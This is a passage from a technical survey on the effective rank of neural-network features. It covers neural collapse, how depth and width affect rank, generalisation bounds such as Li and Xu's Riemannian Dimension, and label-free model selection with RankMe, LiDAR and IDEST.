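| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | One spike | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Linearised (lazy) network | – | – | 0.319 |

Wang and colleagues found that the spectra of the weights and the features behaved alike. They proved that under full gradient descent, with a small enough learning rate and a wide enough layer, the bulk of both spectra stays the same throughout training, although the proof does not exclude a few outliers. They also found that a heavy tail does not by itself ensure good generalisation.

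The timing of the fall in rank helps to separate its possible causes. In Masarczyk and colleagues' experiment, the deeper layers of VGG-19 lost most of their rank within 75 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, weight decay shrinks the initial weights by less than 1% in that time, so it is unlikely to explain this early fall. A few large gradient steps driven by the labels could. Weight decay more plausibly explains the slow changes that continue after the network has fitted its training data, as in grokking.

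### Why neural collapse occurs

The labels also influence where training ends. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced a model that ignores the lower layers and treats each example's last-layer features as free parameters. With $C$ classes of equal size, we can then choose the features $H$ and the output weights $V$ to minimise cross-entropy plus weight decay on both.

For any fixed $V$, finding the feature vector with the lowest loss plus penalty is the same problem for every example of a class. This problem is strictly convex, so it has a single solution, and all examples of the class get the same features.

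That leaves one feature vector per class and a $C\times C$ matrix of scores $Z=VH$. By the two-factor formula, the weight penalty amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on $Z$, so the problem is convex in $Z$. It also treats all classes alike, so averaging a solution over every reordering of the classes cannot make it worse. Some optimal $Z$ must therefore have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Adding a constant to all the scores of an example does not change its predicted probabilities, so the penalty removes any such constant. The result is

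$$Z=a\Big(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Splitting $Z$ evenly between $V$ and $H$ gives class features with dot products $a(\delta_{ij}-1/C)$, which is the geometry of neural collapse, with $C-1$ equal directions. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that there are no other global minima and that every other stationary point has a downhill direction, so gradient descent can escape it.

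Real training applies weight decay to the lower layers' weights, not directly to the features. For wide networks, *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) drops the assumption that features can be optimised freely.

#### When depth pushes rank below the number of classes

The argument changes if several linear layers follow the free features. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies this case without weight decay, where cross-entropy can always fall further as the weights grow. Training then approaches a stationary point of the problem of separating the classes as widely as possible for a given total squared weight.

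If every factor has norm 1 and $r$ equal singular values, each singular value is $1/\sqrt r$. A product of $N$ such factors has norm $r^{-(N-1)/2}$, so solutions with fewer directions produce larger scores. But with fewer directions, the angles between classes are smaller. The table compares three arrangements of ten classes by the smallest gap between the correct score and any other. Each column is scaled so that the value for neural collapse is 1.

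| Arrangement of the ten class means | Rank | 2 factors | 3 factors | 5 factors | 9 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite classes on each of five axes | 5 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 2.17 | 7.0 |
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 2 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 33 |

Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the best solution with three factors and at least six classes, or with four or more factors and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. With infinitely many layers, they proved that the circle is the best of a broad class of symmetric solutions. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) had already found that lower-rank solutions are better than neural collapse under weight decay, including in networks with ReLU layers.

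Width has the opposite effect. In a wide network with small random weights, the scores first change in a direction that already has the symmetric form of neural collapse, with $C-1$ nearly equal singular values. Larger singular values grow faster, but these are so similar that they grow at nearly the same rate, and the network can reach neural collapse before a few directions dominate.

Garrod and colleagues tested this by attaching fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet-20. More layers lowered the effective rank of the average scores for each class, while greater width generally raised it. Depth had a stronger effect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Across 45 MNIST networks, lower effective rank generally went with worse generalisation, and the best networks were at neural collapse, with a rank near nine. Low-rank networks can reach a lower training loss by making more confident predictions,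 even though their classes are harder to tell apart.

Which effect is stronger may depend on the architecture. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for networks with skip connections, finding that neural collapse is optimal. Garrod and colleagues also suspect that skip connections help explain why neural collapse is so common in practice. Results from networks without skip connections may therefore overstate how much depth lowers rank in modern networks.

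### Depth at initialisation

Huh and colleagues argued in 2021 that random deep networks already favour low-rank outputs, because a few directions come to dominate a product of many random matrices. For a linear network with orthonormal inputs and $N$ square matrices of independent normal numbers, with a width far larger than $N$, random-matrix theory gives

$$\text{participation ratio}\approx\frac{\text{width}}{N+1}.$$

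With 1,000 neurons per layer, the participation ratio is about 500 after one layer, 250 after three and 91 after ten.

This effect depends on the initialisation. A product of random rotations preserves all lengths, so no direction shrinks however deep the network is. Skip connections and normalisation can also slow the loss of rank. A low rank at initialisation does not explain a fall during training, but it leaves some directions stronger than others, and training can amplify that difference.

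### When training does not lower rank

In the lazy regime, none of these mechanisms has much effect on the spectrum of the features. Outside it, the objective can still outweigh the effect of depth. Suppose the loss includes the term $-\log\sigma_i$ for every singular value, which rewards spread. The pressure on each value is then $1/\sigma_i$, and the growth equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot\sigma_i}{\sigma_i}=N\,\sigma_i^{-2/N}.$$

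Now the smaller singular values grow proportionally faster at every depth, so the effective rank rises. With three layers, a singular value of 0.01 grows 4.6 times as fast, relative to its size, as one of 0.1. Some self-supervised objectives similarly reward spread. An ordinary prediction loss can also raise the effective rank if the remaining errors lie mostly along directions that are still weak. This happens in the middle phase of the token-frequency toy model, before the rare tokens reverse the trend.

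## Deriving generalisation bounds from effective dimension

The mechanisms that lower effective rank do not guarantee better predictions. Exact formulas connect effective dimension with error on new labels for linear regression on fixed features. Networks that learn their features are much harder to analyse, and bounds based on the feature ranks of deep image classifiers are still far too large to guarantee anything.

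### Ridge regression on fixed features

Suppose the features are fixed in advance, and each label is a linear function of them plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Ridge regression with penalty $\mu$ turns the vector of labels $y$ into fitted values by multiplying it by a matrix $S$:

$$\hat y=Sy,\qquad S=F^\top(FF^\top+\mu I)^{-1}F.$$

The nonzero eigenvalues of $S$ are the shrinkage factors $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, whose sum is the ridge effective dimension $d_\mu$. The fitted values therefore contain $S$ times the label noise, which causes an average squared error of

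$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2d_\mu}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because every factor is below 1, so squaring makes it smaller.

The earlier example, with eigenvalues 16, 4, 1 and 1, has $d_\mu=2.74$ at $\mu=1$. With 100 inputs and noise variance 1, the error due to noise is at most 0.0274, and its exact value is 0.0203. Without a penalty, this error would be 4/100, or 0.04. The penalty also shrinks the true signal. If the true coefficient along every eigenvector is 1, this adds an error of 0.0072, for a total of 0.0274, which is still less than the 0.04 without a penalty.

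The same quantity determines the generalisation gap. Training error underestimates the error on new labels because the fit partly follows the noise in the training labels. For new labels at the same inputs, the mean squared error would exceed the training error by $2\sigma^2d_\mu/n$ on average, or 0.055 in the example. With the same noise variance and sample size, a model with a million features has the same expected gap as one with four if their ridge effective dimensions are equal.

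### A long tail of weak directions can help

Without a penalty, a model with more features than examples can fit noisy labels perfectly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this does no harm. They studied the minimum-norm interpolating solution, which has the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly.

Their theorem uses two effective ranks of the tail, which is what remains of the covariance spectrum after removing the $k$ largest eigenvalues:

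$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

These are the stable rank and the participation ratio of the tail. (*Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) likewise describes $r_k$ as a truncated version of the usual effective rank.) Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. If $k^*$ is well below $n$, the error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

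$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients. The second is small only if the tail's participation ratio is far above the number of examples. A lower bound matches this upper bound, so a large effective rank in the tail is necessary as well as sufficient.

For example, we assume 1,000 training examples, ten directions with eigenvalue 1, a tail of equal eigenvalues that sum to 10, and $b$ below 10.

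| Quantity | Tail of 10,000 directions | Tail of 100,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of the whole spectrum | 20 | 20 |
| Participation ratio of the whole spectrum | 40 | 40 |
| Entropy rank of the whole spectrum (eigenvalues) | 632 | 2,000 |
| $k^*/n+n/R_{k^*}$ | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The spectrum with the higher entropy rank has the smaller error due to noise, while the stable rank and the participation ratio do not distinguish the two spectra. So a lower effective rank is not always better, even in theory.

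The tail helps because it works like a ridge penalty. With so many weak directions, the tail parts of any two inputs are nearly orthogonal and have about the same length. The tail therefore adds approximately a multiple of the identity to $F^\top F$, the matrix of inner products between inputs, whereas ridge regression adds an exact multiple. In the example, the tail has about the same effect on the ten leading directions as a penalty of 10. The solution fits each noisy label mostly through the tail of the corresponding input. A new input's tail is nearly orthogonal to all the training tails, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction.

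The theorem's upper bound on the error in recovering the true signal is small only if the stable rank of the whole spectrum, $r_0$, is small compared with $n$. Good interpolation thus combines a low effective rank overall with a high one in the tail. In infinitely many dimensions, with a fixed spectrum, these two conditions nearly conflict. Among eigenvalues that decay like $k^{-\alpha}$ with logarithmic corrections, only $\alpha=1$ works, and only if the corrections make the sum finite. Both conditions are much easier to satisfy in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples. Even if the main eigenvalues decay exponentially, adding a little equal variance in every direction is enough, provided that the total added variance is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small.

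### The difficulty with learned features

Both results assume that the features don't depend on the training labels, but a trained network's features do. Suppose a network memorises random ±1 labels and its last layer has one active neuron, whose activation on each training input equals the label. The Gram matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the ridge effective dimension is at most 1. The ridge formula would predict a tiny generalisation gap, but accuracy on new inputs is 50%. Nam and colleagues' ResNet-18 is a less extreme case, since its features concentrated on ten directions even when all the labels were shuffled.

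The formula fails because it accounts only for fitting the last layer, while training also used the labels to select one feature from an enormous number of possibilities. One remedy is to learn the features on half of the data and fit the last layer on the other half, so that the features are fixed before the second half is used. If all the data is used for both steps, the bound also has to account for selecting the features.

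Another reason Bartlett and colleagues are cautious about neural networks is that the theorem assumes features with independent components. Very wide networks in the lazy regime behave like linear models on fixed features, but those features don't have independent components, so the theorem doesn't apply directly even to these networks.

### Earlier routes to a bound for deep networks

Norm-based bounds measure the weights. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, review several. One of the best known, by Neyshabur and colleagues, grows in proportion to

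$$\frac{L\sqrt{\text{width}}}{\sqrt n}\;\prod_l\|W_l\|\;\Big(\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|^2}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\|W_l\|$ is the spectral norm and $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared weights. Each fraction is the stable rank of a weight matrix, so lower stable rank makes the bound smaller. The product is the problem. Twenty layers with spectral norm 2 multiply the bound by about a million, whatever the ranks are. The formula also takes no account of which directions the features use.

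Compression bounds apply an inequality like Wilson's to a compressed copy of the network, and low-rank layers are one way to make that copy smaller. The guarantee often covers only the compressed network, and the original may behave differently on new inputs.

Generalisation bounds can also be derived from the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. In *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) split the Jacobian's singular directions at a cut-off. Those above it form the "information" space, in which the network learns quickly, and those below it form the "nuisance" space, in which learning is slow and mostly fits noise. If the labels lie mainly in the information space, a network that stops training early can generalise well. They illustrated this with a linear model that had 500 features,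 200 noisy examples and signal in only five directions. Test error fell within a few steps and then slowly rose. Their neural network analysis covers only one hidden layer with fixed output weights. It also defines the two spaces from a single Jacobian, taken at initialisation or at one point in training, so it is less suited to networks whose features keep changing.

### Li and Xu's theorem

Li and Xu derive a bound from the features that a deep, fully connected network has at the end of training.

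#### How much of the prior lies near the trained network

Wilson's inequality covers only a countable list of models. Networks have continuous weights, and under a smooth prior any single network has probability zero. Li and Xu therefore use the prior probability of all networks that behave almost like the trained one. Let $B(f,\varepsilon)$ be the set of networks whose losses differ from those of the trained network $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, in a root-mean-square sense. For a prior $\pi$ chosen before seeing the data, and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

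$$\text{gap}\;\le\;C\inf_{\varepsilon}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}}\right\}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\log(2n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The inequality holds for all networks at once, so one can apply it to whichever network training produces. A sharper version combines many values of $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a network has a million weights, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and changing any weight by more than 0.1 would alter the outputs noticeably. The set of similar networks then has a probability of about $0.1^{1{,}000{,}000}$, whose negative logarithm is 2.3 million. Dividing by 50,000 examples and taking the square root gives 6.8. If only 1,000 of the weights affect the outputs, the others can take any value, so the negative logarithm falls to 2,300 and the square root to 0.21. The remaining steps determine how many directions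 in weight space affect the outputs.

#### Changing one layer at a time

To see which networks behave alike, one needs to know how a change in the weights alters the output. The usual method is a linear approximation, which works only for small changes. Li and Xu use an exact identity. For two linear layers whose weights change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, it is

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1)-W_2W_1=(W_2+\Delta_2)\,\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1.$$

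If the weights are single numbers that change from 2 to 2.1 and from 3 to 3.2, the product rises by 0.72. The identity gives 3.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.72, whereas the linear approximation gives 0.70.

In a deep network, the corresponding sum has one term per layer. In the term for layer $l$, all earlier layers keep their trained weights, so the input to layer $l$ is the learned feature matrix $F_{l-1}$. All later layers already have their new weights. If $\Delta_l$ is the change to $W_l$ and $M_l$ limits how much the later layers can amplify its effect, then

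$$\|F_L(W+\Delta)-F_L(W)\|_F^2\;\le\;L\sum_{l}M_l^2\,\|\Delta_lF_{l-1}\|_F^2.$$

If a change $\Delta_l$ to $W_l$ acts only on directions orthogonal to the span of the features $F_{l-1}$, then $\Delta_lF_{l-1}=0$. The theorem therefore depends on feature rank even when the weight matrices have full rank.

#### A known subspace

Suppose first that the main directions of $F_{l-1}$ were known in advance. The prior for each neuron's weights could then cover only those directions. For each neuron, the logarithm of the inverse probability under this prior is roughly the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ defined earlier, which adds a logarithm for every eigenvalue above the cut-off. The total for a layer with $d_l$ neurons is therefore roughly $d_l\,d_{\text{eff}}$.

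#### An unknown subspace

The prior must not depend on the training data, so it cannot be built from the main directions, which do. Li and Xu solve this by defining the prior in stages. They draw a rank $r$ at random, then a random subspace of that dimension, and finally weights within the subspace. This adds a term to the bound's complexity, the negative logarithm of the probability that a random subspace comes close enough to the right one. They show that this term is about $d_{l-1}\,d_{\text{eff}}$, where $d_{l-1}$ is the number of inputs to the layer. All neurons in a layer share the subspace, so the term is counted only once per layer.

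Selecting the features roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the total is still far below that of a full-rank layer. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 262,144 weights. If the features use ten directions, the layer needs 5,120 weights within that subspace, and specifying the subspace takes another 10 × 502 = 5,020 numbers. The total of 10,140 is the number of free parameters in a 512 × 512 matrix of rank 10.

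#### The sum over layers

Let $D_l$ be the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ of the features that enter layer $l$. Adding the costs of all the layers gives the Riemannian Dimension, and the informal bound is

$$\text{generalisation gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\sum_l D_l\,(d_{l-1}+d_l)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants, logarithms and the amplification factors $M_l$, which multiply the eigenvalues before they are counted. Li and Xu argue that these factors affect their bound only logarithmically, whereas norm-based bounds multiply by them. They give a one-layer example in which their bound is exponentially smaller than a norm-based one.

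The argument depends on how fast the spectrum decays. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, multiplying them all by a million raises only 20 more above the cut-off. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/k$, the same change multiplies the number above the cut-off by a million, up to the width of the layer. Arputharaj and colleagues note that decay close to $1/k$ is common in real networks, so norms may matter a great deal in practice.

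### What the training set can and cannot reveal

Li and Xu prove two versions of the theorem for networks. The unconditional version replaces the Gram matrix of each layer with

$$F_lF_l^\top+n\,\mathbb E\big[f_l(x)f_l(x)^\top\big],$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the feature vector of a new input $x$. This version still needs a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the outputs, and valid limits on amplification, but it assumes nothing about how training and new features compare. It is also impossible to calculate from the training set, because the expectation runs over all possible inputs.

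The other version uses only the training features, but it needs an extra condition. In directions where the training features exceed the cut-off, the features of new inputs must not be much larger than the training features. In all other directions, they must stay below roughly the same cut-off. The condition must hold at every layer and resolution, for every network within the allowed weight norm. Li and Xu have not proved that it holds for deep networks and pose this as an open problem.

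Hui and colleagues' ResNet-18 collapsed on training images but not in the same way on test images, which shows that a low rank on the training set need not carry over to new images. This gives some reason to doubt the condition but doesn't refute it, because the extra variation on new images may lie below the cut-off.

For a given trained network, one could estimate the missing matrix from fresh inputs, even without labels. Li and Xu mention sample splitting as a possible solution. But anyone who also has labels for those inputs can measure the test error directly.

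Bounding the error rate takes one more step, because a small change in the outputs can make a correct answer wrong. Ledent and colleagues describe the standard solution, a margin loss that counts a correct answer as partly wrong if its score is less than $\gamma$ above the runner-up's. A bound on this loss also bounds the error rate, but it grows as $\gamma$ shrinks.

### What the measured values show

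Li and Xu calculated the Riemannian Dimension of the fully connected MNIST networks and CIFAR-10 ResNets whose layerwise ranks were given earlier. The last column of the table is the square root of the ratio of this dimension to the number of training images (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10), as in the informal bound.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generalisation gap | Riemannian Dimension (millions) | Square root after dividing by $n$ |
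|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 5.96 | 0.0205 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| MNIST, width 128 | 6.17 | 0.0187 | 61.0 | 31.9 |
| MNIST, width 256 | 6.73 | 0.0191 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.43 | 0.0186 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| MNIST, width 1,024 | 14.2 | 0.0215 | 52.7 | 29.6 |
| MNIST, width 2,048 | 35.2 | 0.0160 | 49.7 | 28.8 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 | 0.0210 | 48.0 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 0.0752 | 8.80 | 13.3 |
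| ResNet-32 | 0.46 | 0.0695 | 9.99 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 | 0.0627 | 6.34 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 | 0.0637 | 5.20 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-74 | 1.14 | 0.0615 | 3.24 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 | 0.0576 | 2.58 | 7.2 |

The values 28 and 7 are vacuous as bounds on an error rate, even without the unknown constant. If the Riemannian Dimension of ResNet-110 stayed the same, it would take 2.6 million training images to reduce its value in the last column to 1, and nearly 800 million to reduce it to the observed gap. The case for the measure therefore rests on its trends and on comparisons with other bounds.

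#### Does it follow the gap?

On MNIST, the Riemannian Dimension falls steadily as width increases, while the generalisation gap changes irregularly. The dimension orders 11 of the 21 pairs of networks correctly, about as many as guessing would. This is a weak test because the gaps hardly differ, and with 10,000 test images, an error rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.0014.

On CIFAR-10, the Riemannian Dimension does better, putting 13 of 15 pairs in the right order. ResNet-32 is an exception, with a higher value but a smaller gap than ResNet-20. However, predicting that the network with more parameters has the smaller gap gets 14 pairs right. Only depth varies in this experiment, so any quantity that falls with depth will look successful. Tests like those of Jiang and colleagues, which vary several hyperparameters, would be much more informative.

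#### Why does it fall with width?

Li and Xu attribute the fall in Riemannian Dimension to feature compression, but their published ranks suggest a more complicated explanation for the MNIST networks. Without the logarithms, the bound sums each layer's effective rank times $d_l+d_{l-1}$, and this sum rises from 14.8 million at width 64 to 17.7 million at width 4,096. The Riemannian Dimension still falls because the average logarithm per counted direction drops from about 4.4 to 2.7, which means the eigenvalues are closer to the cut-off in the wider networks. Steeper spectra could cause this, but so could a higher cut-off, which also lowered the count for the input images.

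Compression in the late layers still matters, because it stops the sum from growing as fast as the parameter count. A pair of 4,096-neuron layers would add 34 million to the sum at full rank, but adds only about 0.1 million because those layers use about a dozen directions. Most of the sum comes from the input and the first two hidden layers. Of these, only the second hidden layer compresses much, to about half its full rank in the widest network.

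#### Is it better than other measures?

The Riemannian Dimension is smaller than both of the older measures that Li and Xu calculated. One is a spectral-norm measure, which lies between $2\times10^{15}$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$ for the MNIST networks. The other is a bound on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. The Riemannian Dimension is about a thousand times smaller than this bound for ResNet-110, but only eight times smaller for ResNet-20. It is also smallest for the widest MNIST network, where both older measures are largest.

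The Riemannian Dimension exceeds the parameter count in 12 of the 13 networks, all but the widest MNIST network. The comparison is not entirely fair, because bounds based on parameter counts include factors besides the count itself. Still, the theorem does not give these networks a complexity far below their parameter count.

#### How far do the theorems cover these numbers?

The values come from the version of the theorem with the unproved condition. They also use the product of spectral norms in place of the amplification limit $M_l$. This substitution is valid only if the product at the trained weights also limits amplification in the nearby networks used in the proof, which Li and Xu do not establish. Calculating local amplification directly could give smaller values. The ResNet values would not be proved bounds even if the condition held, because the theorem covers only fully connected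 networks without skip connections.

They also found that the Riemannian Dimension fell by orders of magnitude during training, and concluded that SGD with momentum favours solutions with a low value. They tried no other optimiser, so the experiment does not show whether others would do the same.

#### A proposed regulariser

The bound suggests a training objective that adds the complexity term to the training loss:

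$$\min_f\;\left\{\text{training loss}(f)+C\sqrt{\frac{d(f)+\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right\},$$

where $d(f)$ is the network's complexity. If the generalisation bound holds, the solution has an expected loss close to that of any comparison network $f^*$, up to a term proportional to $\sqrt{d(f^*)/n}$. The proof is short. The bound limits the solution's expected loss by the value of the objective, and that value is no higher for the solution than for $f^*$.

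Li and Xu trained their networks with ordinary SGD and weight decay, not with this objective. The training loss cannot exceed 1, while the complexity terms in the table range from 7 to 33 even with $C=1$, so minimising the objective as it stands would favour a network that gives the same answer for every input over the networks in the table. A practical version would need a much smaller weight on the penalty, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

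### Other recent bounds

Ledent and colleagues derive bounds from low-rank weights instead of features. For a network of width $w$ and depth $L$ whose weight matrices have rank $r$, the number of examples needed grows as $wrL^2$, whereas counting all parameters gives $w^2L^2$. With width 1,000 and rank 10, this is a hundredfold reduction. To handle matrices that are only approximately low-rank, they split the singular values at a threshold. The large ones form a matrix with few free parameters, whose contribution they bound by counting those parameters. The small ones form a matrix with a small norm, whose contribution they bound using that norm. They then choose the threshold that gives the smallest total bound.

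They acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks, and that most research finds low rank in the features, not the weights. If the training features lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, some weight matrix of rank at most $r$ gives the same outputs on the training set. But the two matrices can give different outputs for inputs outside the subspace, so a bound for the low-rank network need not hold for the original one. The condition in Li and Xu's computable theorem addresses this difficulty.

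Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, stay closer to ridge regression. They consider a network at a local minimum of squared loss plus a ridge penalty on the weights. Let $G$ be the average over training inputs of $g_ig_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Their effective dimension is

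$$d=\operatorname{tr}\big((H^{-1}G)^2\big).$$

For a linear model, this quantity is the sum of squared shrinkage factors, which is 2.03 in the ridge example. In a network, it measures how strongly the fitted predictions respond to changes in the labels. Because the gradients cover every layer, it includes the complexity added by selecting features, which a formula for the last layer alone leaves out.

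Their proof replaces one training label with a fresh copy and follows the minimum as it moves. With noise of variance 1, the average squared change in the prediction is at most $4\,\mathbb E[d]/n$. If $\hat L$ is the training loss, defined as half the mean squared error, it follows that

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathbb E[\hat L]\,\mathbb E[d]}{n}}+\frac{2\,\mathbb E[d]}{n}.$$

In the ridge example, this bound is 0.32, about twelve times the true gap of 0.027 in half squared error. Most of the excess comes from the first term, which disappears as the training loss approaches zero.

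Kharel and colleagues also explain when $d$ is small. If $K$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ contain all the gradients, then $d\le K+\varepsilon^2/t$. Here $t$ is the ridge penalty minus a correction for curvature, and it must be positive. With ten clusters of radius 0.1 and $t=0.01$, $d$ is at most 11, however many weights the network has. In their experiments on synthetic and real regression tasks, the bound stayed above the observed gap but close to it, far better than a bound of 28.

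That success comes in an easier setting. The inputs are fixed, so the gap measures only how well the network predicts new noisy labels for inputs it has already seen. How features behave on new inputs, which Li and Xu's condition addresses, does not matter here. The theory also requires squared loss, an explicit ridge penalty and a minimum that moves smoothly as the labels change, and ordinary image classifiers do not meet these requirements.

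Some bounds are informative for real classifiers on new inputs, but most of these do not use feature rank. Ledent and colleagues list several methods, including priors that depend on part of the data, direct optimisation of the bound, and compression of the network. Some apply to a version of the network with random noise in its weights, or to a compressed copy. Li and Xu object that such methods treat the network largely as a black box and don't show how its architecture and features affect generalisation. This criticism is fair if the aim is to explain generalisation. For a guarantee alone, a held-out test set is simpler than any of these bounds. With 10,000 test images not used in training or model selection, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate.

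## Using effective rank to predict accuracy and choose between models

Published correlations between feature dimension and accuracy are positive in some studies and negative in others. Ansuini and colleagues found that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer had higher test accuracy. In the RankMe paper, self-supervised models with a higher effective rank did better. The sign matters in practice because a reliable measure of this kind would let people choose between models without labelled data.

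### RankMe and its conditions

Garrido and colleagues proposed using RankMe, which is computed from singular values, to choose between self-supervised training runs of an image model with different settings. They select the run whose projector outputs have the highest RankMe.

The theoretical argument concerns a linear probe. Let $Y$ contain the correct answers, with one row per class, one column per input and a 1 for the correct class. Ignoring constant terms, a probe on features of rank $R$ gives scores of rank at most $R$, so its squared error on the training inputs is at least

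$$\sum_{r>R}\sigma_r(Y)^2.$$

With ten classes of 100 images each, $Y$ has ten singular values equal to 10. A probe on features of rank 4 therefore has an error of at least 600, compared with 1,000 for a probe that always outputs zero. At rank 10 the lower limit is zero, so adding more directions cannot reduce it.

This argument uses ordinary rank and training error. It does not show that ten equally strong directions are better than ten unequal ones, because the probe can rescale them. To draw conclusions about test accuracy, Garrido and colleagues also had to check that probes did not overfit, that accuracy on the projector's outputs rose with accuracy on the encoder's features, and that ranks on the pretraining images carried over to other datasets. All three held fairly well in their experiments.

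The RankMe paper tested the measure on 110 models from five self-supervised methods, using 11 datasets. When RankMe was used to choose one setting at a time, the chosen models' ImageNet accuracy averaged less than half a percentage point below that of models chosen with ImageNet's labels. Some of these settings directly affect the rank, which probably helped RankMe.

Garrido and colleagues recommend comparing only runs of the same method, since other factors also affect performance. They also call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Some of their full-rank models performed badly, and on a dataset of car photographs the best model from one method did not have the highest rank. RankMe is therefore better for rejecting collapsed runs than for ranking the others.

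Mordacq and colleagues later compared several selection rules on new training runs. Their rule, IDEST, selects the model with the lowest intrinsic dimension, estimated with their shortest-tree method. They also tested the measure from *LiDAR* (2023), which applies the entropy formula to differences between images after discounting differences between altered views of the same image. Computing LiDAR requires knowing how pretraining altered the images, while RankMe and IDEST require only the features. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the model that each rule selected from all the settings tried.

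| Method and network | Worst and best available | RankMe | LiDAR | IDEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5%, 69.1% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 48.4%, 69.1% | 63.6% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9%, 68.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| I-JEPA, vision transformer | 49.0%, 66.5% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

RankMe selected the best model trained with VICReg, whose loss directly rewards spread-out outputs. RankMe did worse with I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image. On average, RankMe's choices were 2.8 points below the best available model, and IDEST's were 2.0 points below. All the selection rules avoided the worst models, but none was best in every case.

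### A comparison of 260 vision models

Choosing between downloaded models is harder because they differ in architecture, width and training method. Arputharaj and colleagues computed label-free measures for 260 vision models and compared them with the accuracy of a linear probe on six datasets. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation across the six datasets for each group. A negative correlation for intrinsic dimension means that lower-dimensional features went with higher accuracy.

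| Models | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Stable rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 260 | 0.09 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.01 | −0.26 to 0.41 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.36 to 0.82 | −0.39 to 0.39 | −0.64 to 0.80 | −0.95 to −0.05 |
| RegNet | 0.70 to 0.94 | −0.83 to 0.12 | −0.16 to 0.60 | −0.64 to −0.25 |
| ResNet | 0.55 to 0.84 | −0.77 to 0.14 | 0.21 to 0.62 | −0.62 to 0.28 |
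| Vision transformer | 0.18 to 0.65 | −0.39 to 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.61 | −0.91 to −0.06 |
| Self-supervised (32) | −0.18 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.89 | −0.88 to 0.28 |
| Supervised (209) | 0.18 to 0.52 | −0.59 to −0.15 | −0.28 to 0.36 | −0.66 to −0.11 |

Within a single architecture, RankMe had a significant positive correlation with accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. Width may explain much of this correlation, since wider models can have a higher rank and are often more accurate. When RankMe was divided by the number of neurons, the correlation was negative in 15 of the 24 combinations. But this is a crude correction for width, because RankMe grows more slowly than width for decaying spectra, so the ratio tends to be lower in wide models even if their spectra have the same shape. Comparing models of equal width would be a better test.

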